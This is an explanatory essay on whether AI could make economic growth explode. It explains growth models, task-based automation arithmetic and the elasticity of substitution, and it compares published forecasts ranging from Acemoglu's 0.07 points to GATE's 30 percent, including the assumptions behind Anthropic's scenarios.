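# Will AI make economic growth explode, and would it take years or decades?

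## What explosive growth means and how economists model it

Explosive growth is growth in economic output at about ten times today's pace. Output here means gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services a country produces in a year, or gross world product, the total for all countries. Gross world product has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, and US income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). Some economists and AI researchers expect machines that can do most human work to bring about explosive growth within years, others expect a slow acceleration over decades, and others expect the economy to keep growing much as before.

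Growth compounds, so doubling times are more informative than percentages. At an annual growth rate of g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times today's |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |

The last row shows the usual threshold for explosive growth. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, defined explosive growth as growth in gross world product of 30 percent a year. At that pace, it said, electrification would take seven years instead of the roughly 70 it took in Britain and the United States. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tightened the definition to a year in which gross world product exceeds 130 percent of its maximum in all previous years.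 Using the previous maximum excludes recoveries from disasters, since an economy that lost 40 percent of its output would grow by 67 percent just by regaining it.

Both definitions concern the whole world. A country that produces a quarter of world output could grow by 30 percent and add only 7.5 percentage points to world growth, so 30 percent growth in one country is quite different from 30 percent growth worldwide.

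### A higher level, a higher rate, a rising rate

Suppose AI makes the economy 10 percent more productive than it would otherwise have been, and the gain takes ten years to spread. The economy then grows about 3 percent a year during that decade, instead of its usual 2 percent. In year eleven, growth returns to 2 percent, but output stays 10 percent above its old path permanently. Economists call this a level effect.

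A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. If growth rises from 2 to 3 percent a year and stays there, output after ten years is again about 10 percent above the old path, so the statistics for the first decade would look the same in both cases. After fifty years the gap is 63 percent and still widening.

Then there is growth that keeps speeding up, which economists call superexponential. It comes in a milder and a wilder form. In the milder one the growth rate itself grows at a steady pace, say from 2 percent to 4 to 8 over successive decades; output becomes enormous but is finite at every date. The wilder form is hyperbolic growth, in which output obeys

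dY/dt = k × Y^c, with c greater than 1.

Here Y is output, k is a constant, and c measures how strongly a bigger economy speeds up its own growth. If c = 2, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. Starting from 2 percent, growth reaches 4 percent after 25 years and 30 percent after about 47 years, and output becomes infinite after exactly 50 years. This is called a finite-time singularity. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the model must leave out something that would stop the process, such as land, energy or the time it takes to build things. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) show that even a small role for a fixed input can remove the singularity. If land is fixed and earns 5 percent of income, and machines can do everything else, growth settles at a constant rate twenty times the rate of technological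 progress.

A singularity in a model can also be far away. If c is 1.1 instead of 2 and growth still starts at 2 percent, the singularity is 500 years away. Whether growth explodes is a separate question from when it does, and most of the dispute over AI is about timing.

The 30 percent threshold specifies how fast the economy must grow but not for how long, so a one-time rise in the level of output can cross it. If automation made the economy ten times larger within eight years, growth would exceed 30 percent a year throughout that period and then fall back. Erdil and Besiroglu count such a surge, possibly temporary, among their three main routes to explosive growth.

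### The production function

To say why AI should do any of this, economists start from a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The textbook version is

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6.

K is capital (buildings, machines, computers), L is labour, and A is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of capital and labour. In competitive markets the exponents are also the income shares, so owners of capital receive 40 percent of national income (the capital share) and workers receive 60 percent (the labour share).

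Economists use the shares as weights to split growth into its sources. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute of the AI company Anthropic, assumes that the US economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. TFP contributes 1 percentage point. Capital grows at 2 percent and has a weight of 0.4, so it contributes 0.8 points. The labour force grows at 0.33 percent and has a weight of 0.6, so it contributes the remaining 0.2. Economists call such a baseline the no-AI path and measure the gains from AI against it.

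Capital alone cannot sustain growth in this formula. If K doubles while L stays fixed, output rises by only 32 percent, and the next doubling of output takes still more machines. Open Philanthropy gives the example of laptops: the first billion good ones help a lot, but after ten billion, another billion adds little because too few people are left to use them. If AI systems could use the laptops as well as people do, this shortage of users would disappear. Doubling the machines would then double output, some of that output could go into more machines, and population would no longer limit growth. Nearly every model of explosive growth includes some version of this step.

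### Tasks, and how well they replace each other

The textbook formula treats labour as a single input, so it is poorly suited to AI that can write software but cannot rewire a house. A task model divides production into many tasks, each of which can be done by people or by capital, which includes AI. Firms choose whichever is cheaper for each task. A task is automated when firms switch it from people to capital.

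How much a switch is worth depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma). When the relative price of two tasks changes by 1 percent, firms change the ratio in which they use them by σ percent. Designing a house and building it have a low σ because extra drawings can't replace construction work. Selling by telephone and selling by email have a high σ because one can often replace the other.

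Consider an economy with two equally important tasks, each producing one unit at the start:

Y = (½ y₁^ρ + ½ y₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Total output begins at 1. Now AI multiplies the output of the first task while the second stays as it was.

| Output of the first task | Total, σ = 0.3 | Total, σ = 0.5 | Total, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 30 |
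| Infinite | 1.35 | 2 | Infinite |

Below σ = 1 every task is essential, and the unimproved task puts a ceiling on the total. It is a weak link. Above 1 the economy can lean on whatever has become cheap, and unlimited progress on one task is enough for unlimited output. (At exactly 1 the total also has no ceiling, though it climbs more slowly.)

The same logic applies to incomes. Each task earns half of all income at the start. If the first task becomes ten times as plentiful and σ is 0.5, its share falls to 9 percent, because its price falls proportionally more than its quantity rises. If σ is 2, its share grows to 76 percent. So when σ is below 1, the improved task becomes a smaller part of the economy, and further progress on it adds less and less to growth.

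Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this into a general formula. If tasks that earn a share s of income become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by the factor (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would give a one-time increase in GDP of about 2 percent at σ = 0.5. For cognitive work, which they estimate is a third of GDP, they calculate that GDP would rise by about 18 percent at σ = 0.3.

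These gains are so small partly because the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed. In practice the people whose tasks machines take over can move to the tasks that remain. If the workers from the first task in the example could all do the second equally well, its output would double, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would rise from 2 to 4. Trammell and Korinek work this out for a whole range of tasks. With capital plentiful, and with b standing for the share of tasks that machines do, output is proportional to

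L × (1/(1 − b))^(1/(1 − σ)).

Growth here depends on the fraction of the *remaining* human tasks that machines take over each year. At σ = 0.5, automating about 1 percent of them a year gives 2 percent growth, while 30 percent growth requires automating about 12 percent every year, even when only the hardest tasks are left. Automation at a steady pace is thus compatible with the modest growth of the past, and growth accelerates only if automation speeds up.

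The choice of σ matters a lot, and economists have not agreed on a value. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

### Where new technology comes from

So far technology has simply arrived. In semi-endogenous growth models it comes from research, and research gets harder as it advances. The core is one equation for the growth rate of technology, g:

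g = ν × R^λ × A^(−β).

R is research input, meaning scientists and their equipment. A is now the stock of technology, and ν is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort when more people work at once. A positive β means each percentage gain takes more research than the last, because the easier ideas have already been found.

A constant number of researchers therefore produces slower and slower growth. For technology to grow steadily, research input must keep growing, and technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research input. This ratio, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues that estimates r at about one third for the US economy. If r is one third, research input has to grow by 3 percent a year for technology to grow by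 1 percent.

A one-off increase in research raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Suppose research input suddenly doubles and then grows at its old pace. With r at one third and λ at 1, technological growth jumps from 1 percent to 2 percent, but half of the extra percentage point disappears within about fourteen years, and technology ends up about 26 percent above its old path. Korinek and colleagues stress that such gains build up slowly, which is one reason research adds little to growth by 2030 in their scenarios.

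AI could change this by letting money buy more research input, in the form of computers. Better technology would then pay for more computers, which would do more research, so R would rise with A instead of with the number of scientists. If machines do all the research and nothing else limits it, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. Automating production as well lowers the value of r needed for acceleration, because output is also reinvested in capital. Erdil and Besiroglu show that automating both can produce hyperbolic growth even with r near one third.

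### Three dates that forecasts confuse

Growth could be said to take off when it first leaves its trend, when it passes 30 percent a year, or when machines take over the last task that limits output. These dates can be decades apart, even in a single simulation. A preliminary simulation by Jones and Tonetti assumes that machines throughout the US economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent instead of 2, exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, provided that machines eventually take over every essential task.

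The dates don't have to come in that order. A burst of rapid automation could lift growth above 30 percent while people still do some essential work, or machines might become able to do everything before their numbers can grow quickly. Once capital needs no labour, its growth rate is the share of output invested, times the output each unit of capital yields in a year, minus depreciation. With 20 percent of output invested and 5 percent depreciation, growth of 30 percent requires each dollar of capital to yield $1.75 of output a year. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration to the present economy, it yields about $0.40. Full automation might raise that yield a great deal, but this is a further assumption, and the increase may take more time.

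### Forecasts and scenarios

Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10 percent chance that AI will drive explosive growth this century. It based this on a more than 30 percent chance that human-level AI arrives in time and, if it does, a more than one-third chance that growth explodes. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warned against placing much confidence in that number.

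Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios for the years to 2030 and attach no probabilities to them. Each describes what would follow if its assumptions held. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. A reader who thinks AI will do far less by then can accept all the paper's equations and still expect ordinary growth. Doubting the 15 percent while accepting the assumption about AI means disputing part of the model, such as its σ or how quickly it lets capital expand.

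## The published scenarios on one scale

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen published estimates of AI's effect on growth over roughly the next decade, dating from March 2023 to September 2025. It reduces each to the percentage points that AI adds to annual growth, given as a number or a range, and the figures run from 0.07 to 30 points. It lists these alongside the accompanying claims about the labour share, employment, computing power and consumer surplus, and for twelve estimates it also lists the main assumptions.

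Twelve of the fourteen scenarios are at 2.8 points or below, and the other two are at 18 and 30. The median is about 0.7 points, counting each range at its midpoint.

### The estimates in the compendium

In the oldest of these scenarios, published in March 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise US labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. That would be similar to the boosts that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. They treated 13 of 39 types of work activity as open to AI, left out outdoor and physical jobs, and concluded that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work. The ten years have no fixed start date because they begin only once adoption is widespread, which in past cases took about two decades from the original breakthrough.

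In June 2023, the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that generative AI would add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. In May 2023, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek had published a rough calculation. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, and cognitive work is 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 18 percent. They spread this gain over ten years and added one point of growth a year for faster innovation, for a total of about 2.8 points a year in Cunningham's table.

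The lowest estimate is from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which first circulated in 2024. He multiplied the share of tasks AI will affect by the average cost saving per task and found that TFP would rise by at most 0.71 percent in total over ten years. In a June 2024 reply, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 points of TFP growth *per year*. They also estimated annual productivity growth of 0.8 points by comparing AI with the digital technology of the 1990s, and 1.3 points by comparing it with electricity in the 1920s.

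Several of the fourteen entries share sources or assumptions, so they are not independent evidence. The European Central Bank and International Monetary Fund estimates use Acemoglu's framework, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, shares his assumption that firms will find it profitable to automate only 23 percent of exposed tasks. The agreement among several institutions on a few tenths of a point therefore largely reflects his paper. The Bank for International Settlements based its 1.5 points of productivity growth on work by Goldman Sachs and by Baily and colleagues, and then calculated the effect on GDP.

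Both high entries assume far more capable AI. Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) simulated an economy in which machines can do every task within 20 years, and growth reached about 18 percent a year. GATE, a 2025 model by the research institute Epoch AI, projects that world output will be growing by 30 percent a year by 2035 under its default settings. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not personally predict such growth for the United States over the next ten years, because his own timelines are longer and the model may be wrong. Cunningham's column is slightly inconsistent, because 18 and 30 percent are total growth rates, while most of the other entries are additions to ordinary growth.

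### Growth claims without a published model

People who run or work at AI companies often forecast much higher growth than most economists do. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas collected several of these forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Jones and Tonetti count him among the writers who derive explosive growth from AI that automates the production of both goods and ideas.

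Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the *New York Times* in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. His company's scenarios, published seven months later, reach that range only in the extreme case.

In August 2026 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised readers on X to start "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s". Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed the post. Moll and Imas take it to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but the phrase they quote gives no doubling time. Two doublings in a decade would need growth of 15 percent a year and three would need 23 percent, so the advice is consistent with annual growth anywhere from Amodei's number to several times Aschenbrenner's.

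In the remarks Moll and Imas quote, Amodei, Douglas and Musk give no argument for these rates. All three have a stake in companies whose value depends on such expectations. That is a reason to want a calculation, though it doesn't make them wrong. Moll and Imas mention motivated reasoning as a possible explanation, but they put more weight on people extrapolating from their own surroundings to the whole economy.

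They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this is not a forecast. They recommend thinking about income levels first, because doubling a country's income in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year.

### The comparison

A total gain of G over n years is equivalent to an annual rate of (1 + G)^(1/n) − 1. Goldman Sachs also estimated that generative AI could raise *world* GDP by 7 percent over ten years, which is about 0.7 points a year. That is less than half of the 1.5 points a year that the same report gives for US labour productivity. Acemoglu's 0.71 percent becomes 0.07 points a year.

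The table also includes the source of Open Philanthropy's 30 percent threshold, Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which assessed how likely the world economy is to grow that fast by 2100. The entries for McKinsey, Goldman Sachs, Aghion and Bunel, Korinek and Suh, and GATE follow Cunningham's compendium. Numbers with a plus sign are additions to ordinary growth, and the others are total growth.

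| Source | Covers | Assumption about AI | Growth per year | Kind of claim | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | US | Affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years | +0.07 points (TFP), ten-year average | Forecast, as an upper limit | Studies of task exposure and cost savings |
| McKinsey, 2023 | 47 countries | Generative AI only | +0.1 to +0.6 points (productivity) | Conditional estimate | Not listed in the compendium |
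| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | US and European comparisons | Resembles earlier general technologies | +0.7 points (TFP) or +0.8 to +1.3 (productivity), next decade | Forecast | Task studies; electricity and the digital wave |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US | Takes over up to a quarter of current work | +1.5 points (labour productivity), ten years from wide adoption | Conditional forecast | Task exposure; past productivity booms |
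| Korinek and colleagues, modest, 2026 | US | Affects 4% of tasks by 2030 | 2.4% (GDP), 2030 | Scenario | Use of Claude at work; AI use by firms |
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns, 2026 | US | Continues past automation | 2.5% (per person), 2075 | Simulation | Private business since 1950 |
| Moll and Imas, 2026 | Advanced economies | Capabilities explode, the economy follows slowly | 4–5% (GDP), next 10–15 years | Baseline, not a forecast | Doubling of income in 15 years |
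| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | US | Affects 12% of tasks by 2030 | 5.4% (GDP), 2030 | Scenario | As in the modest case |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace | US | Machines everywhere improve as fast as computers | Nearly 10% (per person), 2040 | Simulation | The computer industry |
| Amodei, 2026 | Not specified | Powerful AI | 10–15%, no year | Remark | None published |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | US | Does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 | 15.4% (GDP), 2030 | Scenario | As in the modest case |
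| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | Advanced economies | Can do every task within 20 years | About 18% (output) | Scenario | Growth of computing power |
| GATE, 2025 | World | Automates most tasks within two decades | 30% (output), 2035 | Simulation | Scaling of computing power; investment |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Not specified | Automates production and research | 30% or more, within the decade | Claim in an essay | None published |
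| Davidson, 2021 | World | Replaces human labour | Over 30% (output), by 2100 | Probability, at least 10% | 10,000 years of growth; growth theory |

Cunningham's list had nothing between 2.8 and 18 points, but work from 2026 fills part of that gap. The research organisation RAND also has a result in this range, from comparing a world where AI only assists people with one where autonomous AI can replace them. GDP grows 3.8 points a year faster on average in the second world, with a median of 2.6. RAND treats these gains as an upper bound because it assumes that developers succeed in making autonomous AI safe.

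### Where the rows are not comparable

Even on an annual scale, some of the numbers measure GDP and others measure total factor productivity (TFP). In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent above the no-AI path, but TFP is only 0.7 percent above it. The rest comes from investment. The capital stock is 2.3 percent larger, which adds about 0.9 percent to GDP with a capital share of 0.4. Acemoglu's 0.71 percent is a TFP figure, so it should be compared with the 0.7 percent. The two estimates are nearly the same size, but the modest scenario reaches that gain in about four years instead of ten.

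The 15.4 percent in the extreme scenario is growth in the final year. Over the six years from 2024, GDP in that scenario rises by 49 percent, an average of 6.9 percent a year. Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs give averages, so 6.9 percent is the figure to compare with theirs.

Jones and Tonetti report growth per person. They assume that the population grows by 1 percent a year, so their 2.5 percent in 2075 means about 3.5 percent for total GDP. Moll and Imas have also made a public bet in per-person terms, that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would narrowly lose if growth reached the extreme scenario's final rate. That rate is 15.4 percent in logarithmic terms, which equals 16.6 percent in ordinary terms, or roughly 16 percent per person.

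Specialists also confuse levels with growth rates. Korinek and colleagues group the Penn Wharton projections with Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points a year, but the Penn Wharton brief in Cunningham's compendium projects a total gain of 1.5 percent by 2035, about a tenth of what 1.5 points a year would add over ten years.

Anton Shenk's comparison of nine forecasts, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, May 2026), has the same problem. Shenk describes Korinek and Suh's 18 percent as 25 times Acemoglu's 0.71 percent, but 0.71 percent is a ten-year total for TFP, while 18 percent is a yearly rate for output. On an annual basis the ratio is about 250, and somewhat less after allowing for investment and ordinary growth. The quadrillion dollars in the title comes from applying every growth rate to US GDP, even though GATE's rate is for the world. A US economy of about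 $31 trillion that grew by 30 percent a year would produce roughly $430 trillion in 2035, so a gap of nearly a quadrillion makes sense only as a sum over the whole decade.

### Why the forecasts differ

Shenk's explanation of the spread is more useful than his headline number. He traces it to three disagreements and proposes a test for each.

The first disagreement is over which tasks AI can do. Acemoglu separates easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class, and expects AI to make little progress on the hard ones within ten years. Korinek places tasks on a continuum of difficulty and expects AI to do harder ones as computing power grows. Shenk proposes using wages to test the two views. Acemoglu is right if copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep theirs, and Korinek is right if wage gaps between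 occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain. The test can't settle much early on, because even AI that will eventually do every task would probably start with ones like copywriting.

The next disagreement is about whether institutions let firms use what AI can do. Shenk contrasts Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points with barely 0.5 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose economists expect regulation, licensing and liability to slow adoption. Part of the gap arises because Goldman Sachs measures labour productivity, while the OECD's 0.25 to 0.6 points are total factor productivity. The OECD converts its range to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity, and its 2025 update goes up to 1.3. Whether AI use accelerates or levels off in heavily regulated sectors such as health care would test these expectations.

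Forecasters disagree about whether AI can automate innovation. To test this, Shenk would look for more patents per dollar of research spending, less time between starting a project and filing its first patent, and more successful clinical trials. He concedes these signs may take years to appear.

Shenk judged from the evidence available in May 2026 that the sceptics were "winning on points". Wage gaps weren't shrinking, scientific productivity showed no upturn, and Census Bureau data put AI use below 10 percent in most sectors. That last figure makes overall AI use sound lower than it is. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census survey in which 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Neither figure rules out faster growth later, as Shenk acknowledges.

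In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) plotted five published scenarios, including one that ends in human extinction, as paths of world GDP per person to 2050. They attribute the spread largely to who is forecasting, since AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task, and most economists don't. They also say the low estimates consider only the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4.

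This explains the gap between Acemoglu and GATE quite well, but other assumptions must matter too. Jones and Tonetti let machines take over every essential task and still find slow acceleration, because they set the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 0.3. Neither Shenk nor O'Neill and colleagues list this elasticity among their reasons, but it can matter as much as anything they do list, even between forecasters who agree on everything AI will be able to do. Jones and Tonetti's 18 percent gain from unlimited cognitive work becomes 50 percent at σ = 0.5, and at σ = 0.75 GDP rises to 3.4 times its original level.

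### Three positions

The estimates from Acemoglu, McKinsey, Aghion and Bunel, and Goldman Sachs, along with the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, all fall under *little change*, with growth staying below about 4 percent a year. Most of them cover a decade or less and a limited set of tasks, so they are compatible with almost any growth rate after 2040.

GATE and Aschenbrenner project an *explosion within years*, with growth of 30 percent or more by the mid-2030s. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent, the extreme scenario and Amodei's range belong near them on the scale, although none reaches the usual threshold for an explosion; at 10 to 18 percent, the economy doubles every four to seven years. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public summary of the company's scenarios, describes the extreme one as "likely driven by recursively self-improving AI systems". In the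 model itself, however, AI's help with research leaves the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent above the no-AI path in 2030. Self-improvement can affect the model's results only through the assumption about how much work AI will be able to do.

Jones and Tonetti expect an explosion only after decades, if at all, even at the computer industry's pace of improvement. Jones's general explanation is that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. Davidson's estimate covers the period to 2100 and is consistent with either an early or a late explosion.

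Moll and Imas are closest to this last position. They rule out double-digit growth only for the next 10 to 15 years, accept that standard theory permits an explosion, and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. But their baseline of 4 to 5 percent, like the 5.4 percent of the substantial scenario, would be more than twice the growth Americans are used to. Current data can't distinguish between these positions, because the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027.

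## Scenarios built by counting the tasks AI improves

Most of the scenarios at the low end of the scale rest on one piece of arithmetic, and so do Anthropic's three. Suppose 10 percent of all spending in the economy goes on tasks that AI makes 20 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output for 2 percent less, so TFP has risen by about 2 percent. In general,

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP spent on the affected tasks × average cost saving on them.

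Economists know this as Hulten's theorem. It assumes little beyond an efficient economy, but it is accurate only for small changes. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) matters only when savings are large enough to change how much the economy spends on each task.

The formula gives a level effect. Forecasters turn it into a growth rate by dividing it by the number of years they expect the change to take, and that number is a separate assumption.

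### Acemoglu's estimate, input by input

Acemoglu took four numbers from existing research. A 2023 study of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, found that they could significantly shorten tasks worth about 20 percent of US GDP. A 2024 study of computer vision found that firms could profitably automate only 23 percent of the vision tasks open to AI. Two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer service, suggested that AI cuts labour costs by an average of 27 percent. Labour makes up about 57 percent of the cost of the exposed tasks, so the total cost of these tasks falls by about 15 percent.

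0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

This is the 0.71 percent gain over ten years. MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, uses a labour share of 53.5 percent instead and gets 0.66 percent. In his 2024 draft, Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to less than 0.55 percent because he expected AI to save less on the tasks he classes as hard. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he called a gain of that size "better than zero" but disappointing.

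The 27 percent is slightly too low, even if the two results behind it are accurate. It is the average of a 40 percent cut in the time a writing task takes and a 14 percent rise in the number of customer enquiries an employee handles per hour, which are measured in different units. A 40 percent cut in time means 67 percent more output per hour. If both results are put on a logarithmic scale, the average is 0.32 and the ten-year total is about 0.84 percent, which is still tiny.

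When the draft appeared in April 2024, the economist Tyler Cowen remarked that 0.71 percentage points *a year* would have struck him as plausible.

### How the same formula gave ten times as much

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) kept the labour share unchanged and raised the other three inputs. The last column below shows the ten-year gain after each successive change, starting from 0.71 percent.

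| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 50% | 4.6% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 6.8% |

Spread over ten years, 6.8 percent is 0.68 points a year.

The change in exposure accounts for nearly half of the tenfold increase (on a logarithmic scale), and it is the least well supported of the three changes. Studies that rate individual tasks find about 20 percent exposed. The 60 percent comes from a study that rated the abilities a job requires, and it isn't a share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel treat it as one by assuming that exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few sectors. A broader definition of exposure should also include tasks on which AI saves less, but they combine it with a higher average saving.

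Their second change is easier to defend. The 23 percent figure is based on computing costs at the time of the study, so using it for a whole decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. In the computer vision study's projections, if costs fall by 22 percent a year, roughly the recent trend in the cost of computing, about half of the exposed tasks become worth automating within ten years. If costs fall by 50 percent a year, the share rises to about 80 percent.

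For the saving, Aghion and Bunel added an experiment in which programmers gained 56 percent, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was so narrowly defined. They also replaced the 14 percent gain in customer service, a first-month result, with the 25 percent that the same employees reached later. Using the lowest and then the highest value for every input, they get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with Acemoglu's estimate at the very bottom.

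Later estimates go sector by sector and fall within that range. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* estimates a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth and traces how savings in one industry lower costs in the industries that buy from it. A follow-up on the large advanced economies, summarised in SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, varies the speed of adoption. It estimates that labour productivity growth rises by 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in countries with large finance and technology sectors, such as the United States and Britain, and by 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project gains for 65 US industries and estimate up to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year overall. They also allow for the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts towards the industries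 that improve least and slows overall growth.

### Why the effect could stay modest

The argument for a modest effect doesn't depend on Acemoglu's particular inputs. Saving 40 percent on something that makes up a tenth of GDP adds 4 percent to output. Aghion and Bunel tripled one of his inputs, doubled another and raised another by half, and they still found less than one percentage point of extra growth a year. Adding 10 points a year this way would require cost savings worth about as much as the whole economy within a decade.

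History suggests the gains are also slow to arrive and then stop. Factories had electricity for about thirty years before it did much for their productivity, because they kept their steam-age layout, with rows of machines driven by one central shaft. Productivity rose once each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory floor. In the figures Aghion and Bunel use, labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent in 1921–1932, then fell to 1.4 percent. With computers, US productivity growth rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent, then fell to 1.0 percent. Aghion and Bunel expect AI's effect on the production of goods and services to be temporary too, ending when every firm that can use AI does.

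The inputs describe early systems, since both of Acemoglu's experiments date from the first wave of chatbots and the exposure ratings date from 2023. Someone who holds all of these numbers fixed for ten years is in effect assuming that AI will barely improve. Economists at Anthropic have since estimated from conversations with its chatbot Claude that AI makes people about five times as productive on the tasks they bring to it. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, compares Acemoglu's result with the 0.7 to 1.8 points a year that Anthropic derived from such usage data in the same framework. But people presumably bring Claude the tasks it is good at, so we can't infer much about the average task from the fivefold gain.

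Another critique, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole macroeconomic impact but leaves out its most important channels. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge one such omission in their own estimate, which excludes any help AI gives in producing new ideas. They also say the estimate may be too high, because a few large firms already control much of the data and computing power and may keep out competitors.

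I think the objection about early systems is right about Acemoglu's inputs but doesn't undermine his formula. It makes sense to rerun the formula with current measurements and several assumptions about progress, as Anthropic's economists did.

### What goes into Anthropic's model

Korinek and colleagues divide work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as reviewing one contract. AI takes over or assists with some instances, and people do the rest without it. Each scenario consists mostly of five assumptions.

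- **Affected mass (m)** is the share of the economy's work, weighted by pay, that AI can usefully do or assist with.
- **Diffusion (d)** is the share of that work in which people or firms actually use AI.
- **Log gain (a)** is the productivity gain each time they do. A log gain of 0.30 multiplies output per hour by e^0.30, or 1.35.
- **The automation share** is the fraction of AI use in which AI does the work outright instead of helping a person do it.
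- **New tasks** is the number of new tasks for people that appear for every task that AI takes over.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected mass, m | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion, d | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Work done with AI, m × d | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Log gain, a | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% to 57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
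| Automation share | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks per automated task | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The two anchors for mid-2026 differ considerably in quality. The 0.14 comes from a measure of the share of each occupation's working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude a lot. The measure averages 0.22 in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and 0.01 in all others. The 0.14 is probably too low, because the measure counts assistance at half weight, ignores tasks for which people use Claude only a little, and relies on data from late 2025. It also covers only one company's product.

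The 0.10 for diffusion is closer to an informed guess. A Census Bureau survey found that 18 percent of US firms used AI and 23 percent had employees who used generative AI in their own tasks. But a firm counts as a user even if it applies AI to only a few jobs a week, so Korinek and colleagues chose a lower number. No survey yet measures the fraction of individual task instances done with AI, which is the figure they need.

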